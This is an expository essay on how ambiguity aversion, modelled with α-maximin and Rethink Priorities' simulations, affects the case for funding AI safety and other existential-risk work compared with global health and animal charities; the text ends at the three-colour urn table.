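# Ambiguity aversion in cause prioritization and its effect on the case for AI risk work

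## What ambiguity aversion is and how it lowers the value of uncertain projects

Cause prioritization is the attempt to work out which of the world's problems should get the next dollar or hour of work. People who do it formally usually compare projects by expected value, the average of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for acting on known probabilities over unknown ones, even when this means accepting a lower expected value. A donor with this preference values a project less when nobody can say how likely it is to work. This matters most for projects to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

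Those projects look so good because of their expected value. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give three estimates of how many people are still to live, the lowest of which is 100 trillion. On that estimate, cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that many people who share their concern for the far future name artificial intelligence as the leading source of existential risk this century. On the same low estimate, Greaves and MacAskill put the value of AI safety work at 100 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 lives for malaria nets. They also admit that no hard quantitative evidence guides the AI figure, so the probability by which they multiply this enormous stake is a matter of judgement.

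### Known and unknown chances

The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example of ambiguity aversion in 1961. Two urns hold 100 balls each, and every ball is red or black. The first urn has 50 of each colour. You know nothing about the mix in the second. You pick an urn and a colour, draw a ball, and win a prize if the ball is the colour you picked. Many people prefer the first urn whether they are betting on red or on black.

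No single probability fits both choices. If you prefer the first urn when betting on red, you are treating the chance of red in the second urn as less than a half. If you also prefer it when betting on black, you are treating the chance of black in the second urn the same way, but the two chances have to add up to one. These people dislike ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

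Hayley Clatterbuck, a philosopher at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives an example involving a bet in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* (2023). Matt and Pat each give a coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads. Matt has watched 1,000 flips and seen heads about half the time. Pat has no information, so for all she knows the coin is fair or biased to any degree in either direction. Each can choose between a sure $1 and a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails. The bet has an expected value of $2.50 for both of them, so anyone who maximises expected value would take it in either position. If Matt and Pat are averse to ambiguity but otherwise neutral about risk, Matt still takes the bet, while Pat may prefer the sure $1.

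To turn that "may" into a number, we have to stop squeezing Pat's ignorance into the figure 0.5. She can hold imprecise probabilities instead, meaning a set or range of probabilities in place of a single number. There is nothing exotic about this. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), mentions a weather forecaster who can offer only a range, and several forecasters whose figures differ and whom one sees no reason to average. The best-known rule for choosing with such a set is α-maximin. You work out the option's expected value under every probability in the set, keep only the highest and the lowest results, and mix them:

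value = α × (highest expected value) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected value)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, the weight on the highest expected value. Someone with α below 0.5 is ambiguity averse, someone with α at 0.5 is neutral, and someone with α above 0.5 likes ambiguity. (Some economists put α on the other term. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026), for instance, α is the weight on the worst case, so a high α there means strong aversion.)

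Pat's range for the probability of heads runs from 0 to 1, so her worst case is a certain loss of $5 and her best case is a certain win of $10. The bet is therefore worth 10α − 5(1 − α), or 15α − 5, to her. If α is 0.5, it is worth $2.50, the same as for Matt. It beats the sure dollar only if α is above 0.4, so Pat can be slightly averse to ambiguity and still bet. If α is 0.25, the bet is worth −$1.25, and she would turn it down even if the alternative were nothing.

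Now suppose Pat watches some flips until she is satisfied that the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The bet's lowest expected value is now $1 and its highest is $4, and she takes it at any α above zero. In general, α-maximin starts from the midpoint of the range of expected values and subtracts (1 − 2α) times half the range's width. This penalty grows with the aversion and with the width, so evidence reduces it by narrowing the range.

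A weakness of α-maximin is that it uses only the two ends of the range, so a poorly supported estimate at either end changes the result as much as a well supported one would. Buchak uses the rule because philosophers know it best, and says that this is not an endorsement.

The α-maximin model describes some people's behaviour fairly well. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets, each paying out in only one of three states of the world. The subjects knew that one state had a one-in-three chance, but knew only that the chances of the other two added up to two thirds. They could avoid the ambiguity altogether by holding equal amounts of the two uncertain assets. The best-fitting weights leaned only slightly towards the worse case, which is mild ambiguity aversion on average, but an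 α-maximin model was the better fit for 42.9% of the subjects and a model with a single fixed set of probabilities was the better fit for 44.8%. The choices were over experimental tokens, and we don't know how far they carry over to donations aimed at preventing extinction.

### Three kinds of aversion

A donor who turns down a small chance of saving the world is not necessarily averse to ambiguity. Laura Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, distinguishes three attitudes that people commonly group together as "playing it safe."

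Worst-case risk aversion means giving extra weight to the worst states of the world when the probabilities are known. Extinction is among the worst possible states, so this attitude strengthens the case for existential risk work.

Difference-making risk aversion is an aversion to the risk that one's own action will achieve nothing or do harm. Duffy's example is a choice between saving 10 people with 99% certainty and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The gamble has the higher expected value, 12 lives against 9.9, but it will almost certainly save nobody. This aversion weakens the case for existential risk work, since any one project will probably not avert a catastrophe.

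Ambiguity aversion weakens the case for AI risk work because the chances of success are unknown. It does so most for projects that could backfire and raise the risk they were meant to lower. In Rethink Priorities' models, the riskier projects came out worse than doing nothing when ambiguity aversion was high enough.

Ambiguity aversion and risk aversion are easy to confuse because they can produce the same behaviour. To model worst-case risk aversion, Clatterbuck borrows a weighting from Buchak that squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. Matt, who knows his coin's odds, will end up with at least minus $5 and has a 0.5 chance of getting $15 more than that. Squaring 0.5 gives 0.25, so the bet is worth −5 + 0.25 × 15, or minus $1.25, to him. This is the same value it had for Pat at α = 0.25, and both refuse it. Another thousand flips would distinguish the two attitudes.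 If the coin kept landing heads half the time, Pat would accept the bet, but Matt would still refuse because he already knew the odds and disliked the gamble anyway.

In a 2019 lecture at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Buchak distinguished attitudes to ambiguity from attitudes to risk. Attitudes to ambiguity concern which probability to use when you are unsure of the true one, while attitudes to risk concern how much an outcome with a given probability should count. A person can combine any attitude to ambiguity with any attitude to risk.

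### What exactly is wrong with an unknown chance?

People can dislike ambiguity for different reasons. In reply to a reader's question about her post, Clatterbuck listed three approaches and acknowledged that someone might hold more than one.

One approach, which underlies α-maximin, is to give extra weight to the worse probabilities. On this view, an unknown chance is bad because it might turn out to be unfavorable, so Pat should give extra weight to the possibility that the coin never lands heads and, in the extreme case, act as if it never does.

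Another is to revise the probabilities. When the evidence is thin, you move your estimate back towards what you would have assumed without it, then maximise expected value in the usual way. If a charity is roughly estimated to be a thousand times better than its rivals, you lower that estimate towards the record of charities in general. This is advice about what to believe, and a person who follows it has no objection to unknown probabilities as such. Pat would still take her bet, because she has no evidence and her 0.5 is already her starting assumption.

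The last approach is to avoid such bets as bad in themselves, on the grounds that it is irrational to bet when you don't know the chances, whatever the possible chances are.

These attitudes can lead to different choices. Suppose one urn holds 100 balls, at least 50 of them red and the rest of unknown colour, while another holds 100 balls of which exactly 50 are red. You win if you draw red. Someone who gives more weight to the worse probabilities has no reason to avoid the first urn, since its worst possible mix is as good as the second urn's, but someone who thinks unknown chances are bad in themselves still has one. Similarly, a donor who gives more weight to the worse probabilities will place less value on a project that might achieve a great deal or very little but could not do harm, though they will never consider it worse than keeping the money in the bank. Whether any of these attitudes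 is justified is disputed, but the comparison that follows relies only on giving more weight to the worse probabilities.

### A sure programme, an insurance policy and a lottery ticket

Buchak compares three ways of spending the same small sum. In her toy model, the world has three possible outcomes: a catastrophe such as nuclear war, worth −100; a neutral outcome, worth 0; and a triumph such as colonising other galaxies, worth 100.

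A sure programme makes things slightly better if the world stays on its neutral course, and Buchak sets the benefit at 1 unit on average. Her real-world examples are malaria nets and cash transfers to people in need. What she calls existential insurance lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 0.01, which is also worth 1 unit on average because the catastrophe is 100 units worse than the neutral course. Her examples are campaigns against nuclear weapons and for pandemic precautions. She does not discuss AI safety work, but it fits the definition when it aims to make a catastrophe less likely. An existential lottery ticket, such as SpaceX's plan to colonise Mars, raises the probability of the triumph by 0.01, again worth 1 unit on average. Someone who maximises expected value is indifferent among the three.

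Then she adds the ambiguity. Suppose the donor does not know that the insurance lowers the probability of catastrophe by exactly 0.01, and knows only that the reduction is 0.01 give or take some amount s. The expected value of the insurance now lies anywhere from 1 − 100s to 1 + 100s. Putting these two ends into α-maximin gives

value of the insurance = 1 + (2α − 1) × 100s

For a donor with α = 0.25 and s = 0.008, that is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6. The sure programme is still worth 1. The lottery ticket, if its effect is equally uncertain, is also worth 0.6, because α-maximin gives the same value whether the ambiguity concerns a disaster or a great success.

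Buchak caps s at 0.01, where the insurance might do nothing but cannot make the catastrophe more likely. The formula also works for higher values of s, which can represent projects that might backfire. The table keeps α at 0.25. Its last two rows use values of s above Buchak's cap, and a negative reduction in those rows means that the project has raised the risk.

| s | Possible reduction in the probability of catastrophe | Lowest and highest expected value | Value at α = 0.25 |
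|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 0.008 | 0.002 to 0.018 | 0.2 and 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0 to 0.02 | 0 and 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.03 | −1 and 3 | 0 |
| 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.04 | −2 and 4 | −0.5 |

At s = 0.02 this donor is indifferent between funding the insurance and doing nothing, and at higher values of s she would pay to stop it. The insurance's expected value, calculated at the midpoint, is 1 unit regardless of s.

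How much ambiguity aversion lowers a project's value depends heavily on which side of Buchak's limit the project falls. If backfire is impossible, the insurance keeps at least 2α of its original value, which is half for this donor. Halving the value matters little for a project that starts far above the alternatives. Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate makes AI safety work 4,000 times as valuable as malaria nets. If their figure is the middle of a range that begins at zero, a donor with α = 0.25 still values the work 2,000 times as much as nets. Even at α = 0.01, which is close to considering only the worst case, the donor values it 80 times as much.

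When a project could backfire, the size of the stake doesn't affect whether its value is positive or negative, because the stake multiplies the bad end of the range as well as the good. The sign depends only on α and on how wide the range is compared with its midpoint. If the value is negative, a bigger future makes the project look worse. Insurance valued at −0.5 when the catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units is valued at −500 when the loss would be 100,000.

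These calculations treat the probability of catastrophe without the donation as known and only the donation's effect as ambiguous. With AI, both are uncertain, and Buchak notes elsewhere in the article that a gift can appeal to an ambiguity-averse donor because it hedges against ambiguity already present in the world.

Her most surprising result is that only ambiguity aversion can make someone prefer the sure programme to both the insurance and the lottery ticket. Someone with worst-case risk aversion wants a unit of benefit to go to the worst states of the world, which is where the insurance puts it, so they rank the insurance first, the sure programme second and the lottery ticket last. Someone who likes risk has the reverse order. If a donor has both kinds of aversion, worst-case risk aversion favours the insurance and ambiguity aversion favours the sure programme, so whether they buy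 the insurance depends on which is stronger.

The result assumes that the three programmes are equally good on average, which in practice they won't be. When they aren't, the attitudes only raise or lower each programme from its position under expected value. The result also doesn't hold for a person who cares only about the worst possible outcome. The insurance makes the catastrophe less likely without ruling it out, so that person would prefer a programme that slightly improves every state, including the catastrophe. Finally, Buchak is considering attitudes to how well the world goes overall. A donor with difference-making risk aversion, which concerns the donor's own contribution, can also rank the sure programme first, even when every probability is known.

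## How Rethink Priorities modelled the penalty on existential risk projects

Buchak's comparison uses invented numbers. In 2023 Rethink Priorities made a similar one using estimates for real charities and some hypothetical existential risk projects, as part of its CURVE series ("Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation"). *Causes and uncertainty*, the introduction to the series, says the aims were to consider alternatives to maximising expected value and to explore what maximising it would mean in practice. In particular, the researchers wanted to test the claim that anyone who maximises expected value should put existential risk ahead of everything else.

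The answer depends partly on how long the danger lasts. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, existential risk is high now because of AI and other threats, but will fall to almost nothing if humanity survives this period. David Rhys Bernard gave reasons to doubt this hypothesis in one report in the series, and Arvo Muñoz Morán showed in another that the value of reducing risk is very different if the risk stays constant. Laura Duffy addressed the other aim in her October 2023 report, where she examined how the ranking of causes changes when donors are averse to risk or ambiguity.

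### The projects

Duffy compared existential risk work with malaria nets from the Against Malaria Foundation, lobbying for road safety laws, campaigns to get companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and two ways of improving the lives or deaths of farmed shrimp. She measured the benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count years of healthy life lost to illness or early death, and converted animal suffering into the human equivalent.

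Duffy modelled two types of existential risk project, "risky" and "conservative". The risky project is less likely than the conservative one to affect existential risk at all, and any effect it has is less likely to be good, but its effect is larger on average. Duffy defines the types by these odds and effect sizes, and neither is specific to AI, so applying her results to AI safety work requires first deciding which type a given project fits.

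She then ran each profile under two assumptions about how long the change in risk lasts. In the "near-term" version it lasts between 100 and 1,000 years, and in the "long-term" version between 10,000 and 100,000 years, each with 90% confidence. Even the longer period is short compared with the futures that Greaves and MacAskill consider.

### How ambiguity enters

A project's expected value is the amount it lowers existential risk multiplied by the value a catastrophe would destroy. We don't know exactly how much a project lowers the risk, so Duffy simulated many possibilities. In a companion report for Rethink Priorities, she lists what varies: whether the project has any effect, whether the effect is good or bad, how much it reduces the risk if it succeeds, and how large a backfire is compared with a success. Each simulation combines one set of answers into one estimate of the expected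 difference the project makes.

A donor who is neutral about ambiguity averages these estimates. For an ambiguity-averse donor, Duffy used a function that gives disproportionate weight to the worst estimates, and she applied it at two levels of aversion. Her summary describes the function in words but doesn't give its formula or the weights used at each level.

A simpler function can stand in for Duffy's to show how such a rule behaves. It draws two of the simulated estimates at random, keeps the worse one, and averages the results over all possible draws. This gives bad estimates more weight and good ones less, because the result is good only when both draws are good. The table applies this function and α-maximin to three imaginary projects, each with 100 simulated estimates. The last project has the same odds as the risky scenarios in Duffy's companion report, where a project has a 20%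 chance of having any effect and any effect has a 45% chance of being harmful.

| Simulated estimates | Plain average | α-maximin, α = 0.25 | Worse of two draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 at +100, 89 at 0 | 11 | 25 | 1.2 |
| 11 at +100, 88 at 0, 1 at −50 | 10.5 | −12.5 | 0.2 |
| 11 at +100, 80 at 0, 9 at −50 | 6.5 | −12.5 | −7.4 |

Under α-maximin, one bad simulation in 100 lowers a project's score as much as nine equally bad ones would, whereas under a rule that weights all the estimates, the penalty depends on how many are bad.

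The drawback is that Duffy's method needs a probability for every possible estimate, whereas α-maximin needs only the range. This makes her donor rather different from someone facing Ellsberg's second urn. A donor who can say that a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and that 45% of effects are bad, can work out a single overall probability of success. The donor dislikes the spread of the estimates around their average, and one could reasonably call this risk aversion about reductions in risk. Duffy lists the model among her difference-making ones, under the name "expected difference made."

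### What the model found

The table below gives scores from Duffy's 6 November 2023 revision of the Rethink Priorities report. Each score expresses the value per $1,000 spent as a power of ten, so 3 means a gain of 1,000 units and −3 means a loss of 1,000.

| Project | No ambiguity aversion | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risky existential risk project | 5.0 | 3.7 | −5.1 |
| Long-term conservative existential risk project | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
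| Near-term risky existential risk project | 3.2 | 1.7 | −3.1 |
| Near-term conservative existential risk project | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Reducing ammonia on shrimp farms (hypothetical) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Duffy advises comparing scores within a column, because the units can differ between models. Without ambiguity aversion, the long-term risky project is the best option in the table and does about 80 times as much good per dollar as cage-free campaigns. At the lower level of aversion, it does about 6 times as much. At the higher level, it is the worst option in the table and worse than not donating.

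The value of the long-term conservative project barely changes. It is about 30 times as good as cage-free campaigns with no ambiguity aversion and about 40 times as good at the higher level of aversion, because the campaigns lose slightly more value than it does. It is still more than 1,000 times as good as malaria nets. So a donor who accepts the long time horizon and has a conservative project to fund would respond to ambiguity aversion by switching from one existential risk project to another rather than leaving the field.

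Assuming a longer future does not make the risky project worthwhile. At the higher level of aversion, lengthening the period of effect about a hundredfold lowers the project's value from roughly −1,300 to −130,000 units.

### Adding ambiguity aversion to worst-case risk aversion

Duffy added the same kind of weighting to a model of worst-case risk aversion that uses Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. The model has eight states of the world, one for each combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future.

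Worst-case risk aversion should in principle favour existential risk work, but it also favours cage-free campaigns, because hen suffering is also one of the bad states in the model. Under moderate risk aversion, the long-term risky project's lead over those campaigns therefore falls from about 80 times to about 16 times. Duffy then added the higher level of ambiguity aversion, which outweighed any benefit the risky project got from worst-case risk aversion. The risky project's score fell from 4.3 to −4.2, while the conservative project's fell only from 3.9 to 3.6.

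In this version, the extra weight could fall on the simulations where the project does worst or on those where the world as a whole is worst. Duffy's summary does not make clear which, but two details suggest that the weight depends on the project's effect. She reports one result from this model as the change compared with doing nothing. And in her companion report, the projects that turn negative here are the same ones that turn negative under "expected difference made." If the weight depended on the state of the world, it would go mostly to simulations with high background risk and a great deal of animal suffering. A small project hardly affects which simulations those are, so unless it were more likely to backfire in them, it would still lower the risk there on average and keep a positive value.

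If this reading is right, both versions model difference-making ambiguity aversion, which is a dislike of not knowing the probabilities of the effects of one's own action. A donor who instead dislikes ambiguity about how good the whole world will be could reach a different conclusion.

### Backfire and low odds of success

A risky project is more likely than a conservative one to do nothing, and its effect is more likely to be harmful. The shrimp project helps show how much the first difference matters. Duffy gives shrimp a 40% chance of being sentient on average, so the money may well achieve nothing, but she assumes that the downside is small. With no ambiguity aversion, the project is about 80 times as good as malaria nets, and at the higher level of aversion it is about 4 times as good. This penalty is heavy, but the project's value stays positive because it has no serious chance of backfiring.

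In the companion report, which counts only the next 120 to 180 years, Duffy tests twelve versions of a $100 million existential risk project. In all three versions in the table, a successful project reduces existential risk by 0.5 to 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars.

| Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is harmful | Value relative to malaria nets, no ambiguity aversion | Value relative to malaria nets, higher ambiguity aversion |
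|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | about 10 times | about 8 times |
| 90% | 45% | about 5 times | under 2 times |
| 20% | 45% | about 0.7 times | worse than doing nothing |

The first two rows differ only in the chance that an effect is harmful, and the penalty is clearly larger when that chance is higher. The project in the last row has only a 9% chance of doing harm overall (20% × 45%), compared with about 40% for the project above it, but it is the one whose value turns negative. Its good results all fall in the best 11% of simulations, which get the least weight. Its backfires can also be as large as its successes, while Duffy caps the other two projects' backfires at 60% of a success.

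A project's value can therefore be negative only because it might backfire, but low odds of success contribute to that result. None of the twelve versions has a low chance of any effect but a reliably good effect when there is one, so the report has no result for such a project. One version has the same odds as the last row but a larger payoff. It reduces risk by 50 to 150 basis points per billion dollars if it succeeds, which makes it about 40 times as good as malaria nets in expectation, but it is still worse than doing nothing at the higher level of ambiguity aversion.

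Difference-making risk aversion penalizes existential risk projects much more. In both of Duffy's models of it, a project gets credit only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Under moderate aversion, even the long-term conservative project scores −3.8 in both models. In one of them, a donor would fund none of the existential risk projects if they needed at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people to prefer that to saving 10 for certain. A risk-neutral donor would need only a 1% chance.

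The stand-in function, which draws two outcomes and keeps the worse, shows why. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe and a one-in-ten-million chance of causing one has positive expected value. Under this function, though, an averted catastrophe counts only if both draws produce one, which happens once in a trillion, while a caused catastrophe counts if either draw produces one, which happens about twice in ten million. Almost any chance of backfire is therefore enough to make the project negative. Under "expected difference made," by contrast, lowering the probability of catastrophe is enough to count as success, and a conservative project does this in most simulations.

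### Limits and readers' objections

Duffy acknowledges that many of the inputs are guesses or matters of judgement, which is a serious limit because the result depends so much on the assumed chance and size of a backfire. In the companion report, she also points out that some of her assumptions favour existential risk work. Every project starts with a positive expected value, and no backfire is larger than a success would have been. Someone who thinks an AI project's potential harm exceeds its potential good would get a worse result for it than she does. Other assumptions favour the alternatives, such as the small downside she assigns to health and animal charities.

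The comparison with cage-free campaigns also depends on how much a hen's welfare matters. Duffy assumes that a sentient hen can gain or lose, on average, 29% as much welfare as a human. If the figure is between 1% and 4%, she expects the campaigns to be within a factor of ten of malaria nets.

The models cover a small donation to one cause at one time. They leave out diminishing returns, indirect effects, and the possibility of spreading donations over several causes or years. The last omission matters because a donor who dislikes uncertainty has an obvious reason to diversify.

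One reader also thought the 100,000-year cap on the effect was too low if the alternative is extinction. A higher cap would make the conservative project look even better, but would make the risky project look worse to a strongly ambiguity-averse donor. The same reader preferred to judge an action by the probabilities available beforehand, and objected to valuing only averted catastrophes because nobody could know that a particular donation had averted one. This objection counts against the difference-making models that produced the −3.8, but "expected difference made" already values changes in probability.

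Another reader pointed out that DALYs were designed to measure health, not wellbeing. Pain relief for a dying patient, for instance, may hardly count. This reader did not think this changed the report's conclusions, but warned against using DALYs for real funding decisions. Readers' comments also led Duffy to update her figure for the burden of malaria, which made no discernible difference to the results.

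### How the organisation uses risk attitudes now

Rethink Priorities adopted a wider approach to risk in a 2023 statement. Its researchers found no decisive argument for any one decision theory. They would keep calculating expected value but also use theories such as risk-weighted expected utility, looking for options that do well under several theories. The statement cited Duffy's work on chicken campaigns.

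In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among specialist funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, supports AI safety work and is run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. The model behind the Cross-Cause Fund draws on the CURVE series. Donor Compass, an online quiz that turns a person's moral and empirical assumptions into a suggested split, uses the same model.

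The model simulates how much good each fund does, then scores the results for six time periods under eight risk profiles. The profiles range from plain expected value to ones that discount optimistic scenarios or give a lot of extra weight to avoiding harm. The researchers combine these scores with different worldviews, which are sets of assumptions about things like the moral weight of animals, the importance of the far future and the right attitude to risk. Some of these assumptions help the AI fund directly. In the launch version, a worldview that includes a 10% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe takes 10% off the score of every fund that does not work on AI risk.

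Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the current account of the model, names no profile for ambiguity aversion. It describes risk-averse worldviews as penalising the chance of having no impact or doing harm. The model may still apply something close to Duffy's ambiguity aversion. It scores catastrophic risk funds in expected years of life saved, so each simulated figure is already an estimate of an expected difference. Giving extra weight to the worst figures would therefore have much the same effect as her function did in 2023. A fund whose simulations include backfires would lose the most.

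The model can also handle unknown chances with what its makers call a cluelessness discount. A worldview can leave out a fund's effects in some period if it treats the best guess about whether they are good or bad as arbitrary. This is a smaller penalty for a project that might backfire, because the disputed effects then count as zero and can't make the project's value negative.

As a fund grows, extra money can become less effective because projects become less likely to succeed or more likely to backfire. The current version of the model represents both as a fall in overall effectiveness, but Duffy's results suggest that the difference between them could be large for an ambiguity-averse donor.

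The researchers also warn that nobody knows how to divide total extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear threats, and that small changes in these shares can shift a significant part of the money. They publish the recommended split on the fund's website and revise it as their inputs change. The first distribution, of more than $700,000, followed that split, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*.

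## Whether it is rational to avoid unknown probabilities

Rethink Priorities' models show how ambiguity aversion changes a ranking of causes, but not whether a donor ought to be averse to ambiguity. Its defenders usually start by pointing out how little we know, and its critics by pointing to the choices it leads people to make, some of which look foolish.

### Thin evidence and sure gains

In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010), Elga uses an example to show why exact probabilities can seem unreasonable. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you are asked how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. Even a cleverer person with the same evidence would have no better grounds for saying 54% than 18%. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, held that imprecise probabilities are the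 proper response to such evidence. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argue similarly that when any choice of probability would be arbitrary, it is more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise.

If they are right, an option can have a range of expected values, and we need a further rule to choose between options. That doesn't justify aversion, because one such rule is α-maximin with α at 0.5, which gives the worst and best expected values equal weight. But it does remove the objection that an averse donor is ignoring the correct expected value.

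Elga thinks the argument fails because there is no good rule for acting on imprecise probabilities. Suppose he tells you in advance that he will offer you two bets on whether it rains tomorrow, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both makes no sense. Yet if your probability of rain is a range from 10% to 80%, many rules for imprecise probabilities let you refuse each bet. Elga admits that he has no further argument against anyone who finds refusing both acceptable, as the philosopher Isaac Levi did.

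Someone using α-maximin with α = 0.25 values Bet A at about −$0.63 and Bet B at about −$3.13, so if she considers them one at a time, she rejects both and misses a guaranteed $5. Donors can make the same mistake. Suppose two research programmes on Alzheimer's disease rest on opposing theories of its cause. A donor might reject each because its chances are unknown, even though one is likely to succeed if the other fails. Buchak argues that ambiguity aversion is a reason to split the money in cases like this, because each gift insures against the other having poor odds.

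The bettor avoids this mistake if she looks ahead and considers everything she will hold. If she takes Bet A, she will then want Bet B, because adding it turns a gamble into a sure $5. If she refuses Bet A, she will refuse Bet B as well and end up with nothing. So she takes both, as would anyone with α below 0.5.

Elga has a separate objection to rules that are strict enough to avoid the problem, such as betting as if the probability were the midpoint of the range. With a range of 10% to 80%, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45. But if the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it is odd to think that it supports an exact price. This objection is weaker against an ambiguity-averse donor. At α = 0.25, she would pay up to $27.50 for the ticket but would want at least $62.50 to sell one, and between those prices she would do neither. These prices are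 also exact, but they depend partly on α, which describes her own attitude, so the evidence doesn't have to determine them by itself.

### Does expected value reward ignorance?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a more practical defence of well-grounded estimates in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If you take the guess at face value, you should let the child drown. Karnofsky also worried that if donors fund whatever has the highest estimate, charities have no reason to publish details that might lower it, and nobody has much reason to pay for a sceptical investigation.

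Clatterbuck presents these as reasons for ambiguity aversion, but Karnofsky's own remedy is Bayesian adjustment, which moves a rough estimate back towards one's starting assumption, or prior. He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A beer-rating site he cites makes this adjustment by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, its overall average, to every beer. The same formula lowers the first restaurant's rating to about 3.97 and the second's only to about 4.70.

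For charities, Karnofsky's GiveWell post uses bell curves. If the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is X with an error whose standard deviation is s, the adjusted value is

X / (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 becomes 5 if s is 1, but only about 0.1 if s is 10.

In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that this is a way of calculating expected value, not an objection to maximising it. He also noted that the adjustment works in both directions, so a rough estimate that a charity is unusually bad should be revised upward. Ambiguity aversion, by contrast, only lowers a project's value. A donor who has already adjusted an estimate for its roughness needs a separate reason to also subtract a penalty for it.

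Dario Amodei, who wrote up the mathematics for Karnofsky, replied that the practical objection still matters because, even if expected value is the right goal, explicit calculations of it are often so unreliable that rules of thumb do better. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further, saying that adjusting a probability and then maximising expected value is not enough, because we should be more hesitant to act when we are less sure of the reasoning. This comes closer to ambiguity aversion, though one could also read it as advice for people who don't trust their own adjustments.

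Maximising expected value can justify a great deal of sceptical inquiry, as long as the findings could change the decision. Suppose $1,000 of medical research is equally likely to save four lives or none, while another programme reliably saves one life for the same money. Research is the better choice because it saves two lives on average. But if a study could reveal which possibility is true, you could fund research only if it works and the reliable programme otherwise, saving an average of 2.5 lives per $1,000. It would be worth spending up to a fifth of the budget on that study.

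### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but however small a probability you give it, the stranger can name enough victims to make paying the better option in expectation.

Karnofsky's formula gives a reason to refuse the mugger. If the error in a claimed value X is as large as X itself, the adjusted value is X / (1 + X²), which shrinks as X grows beyond 1. A threat worth 10 units is adjusted to about 0.1, and one worth 1,000 units to about 0.001. This result depends on the formula's use of bell curves. Ord objected that they are the wrong shape for a case like the mugger's. If extreme outcomes are more common than a bell curve implies, the adjusted value may not fall as the threat grows.

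Clatterbuck suggests that ambiguity aversion also helps. There are so many rocks that even a tiny probability that they are conscious, to use her example, could put their welfare ahead of everything else. But we have far worse grounds for estimating that probability for rocks than for shrimp. Someone who ignores the rocks for this reason may be averse to ambiguity.

α-maximin is a weak defence against the mugger, though. Suppose the chance that the threat is real lies between zero and one in a trillion. A donor with α = 0.25 only halves the value of paying, as with insurance that can't backfire, so the mugger can respond by doubling the number of victims. The donor can refuse every version of the threat only if α is zero or if paying might backfire on a similar scale, for example because another stranger might use the same powers to punish people who pay.

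A more direct response is to round small probabilities down to zero. If you do this for every chance below one in a billion, you also have to ignore a lottery ticket whose odds you know exactly. Rounding down only poorly grounded small probabilities avoids this. The idea is that nobody can reliably tell a guess of one in a trillion from zero, so the guess shouldn't determine a decision just because someone has multiplied it by a huge number.

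Even this narrower rule needs a threshold, and any threshold is arbitrary. The result can also depend on how finely you divide the possibilities. A danger with a chance of one in 100 million is above the one-in-a-billion threshold, but if it could happen in a thousand equally likely ways, each way falls below it. Donors who each round down the effect of their own gift could also ignore a large combined effect. A donor who rounds down at least states which chances they are ignoring, whereas α-maximin only reduces the weight of those chances, so the mugger can still raise the stakes to compensate.

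### The three-colour urn

The main formal objection to ambiguity aversion comes from another of Ellsberg's examples. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. You draw one ball and win $100 if it is a colour you have bet on. The last column of the table shows each bet's value under α-maximin at α = 0.25.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Value at α = 0.25 |
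|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| 2 | Black | 0 to 2/3 | $16.67 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $50.00 |
| 4 | Black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 |

People often prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3, choosing the bet with known odds in each pair. The α-maximin rule ranks each pair the same way whenever α is below 0.5.

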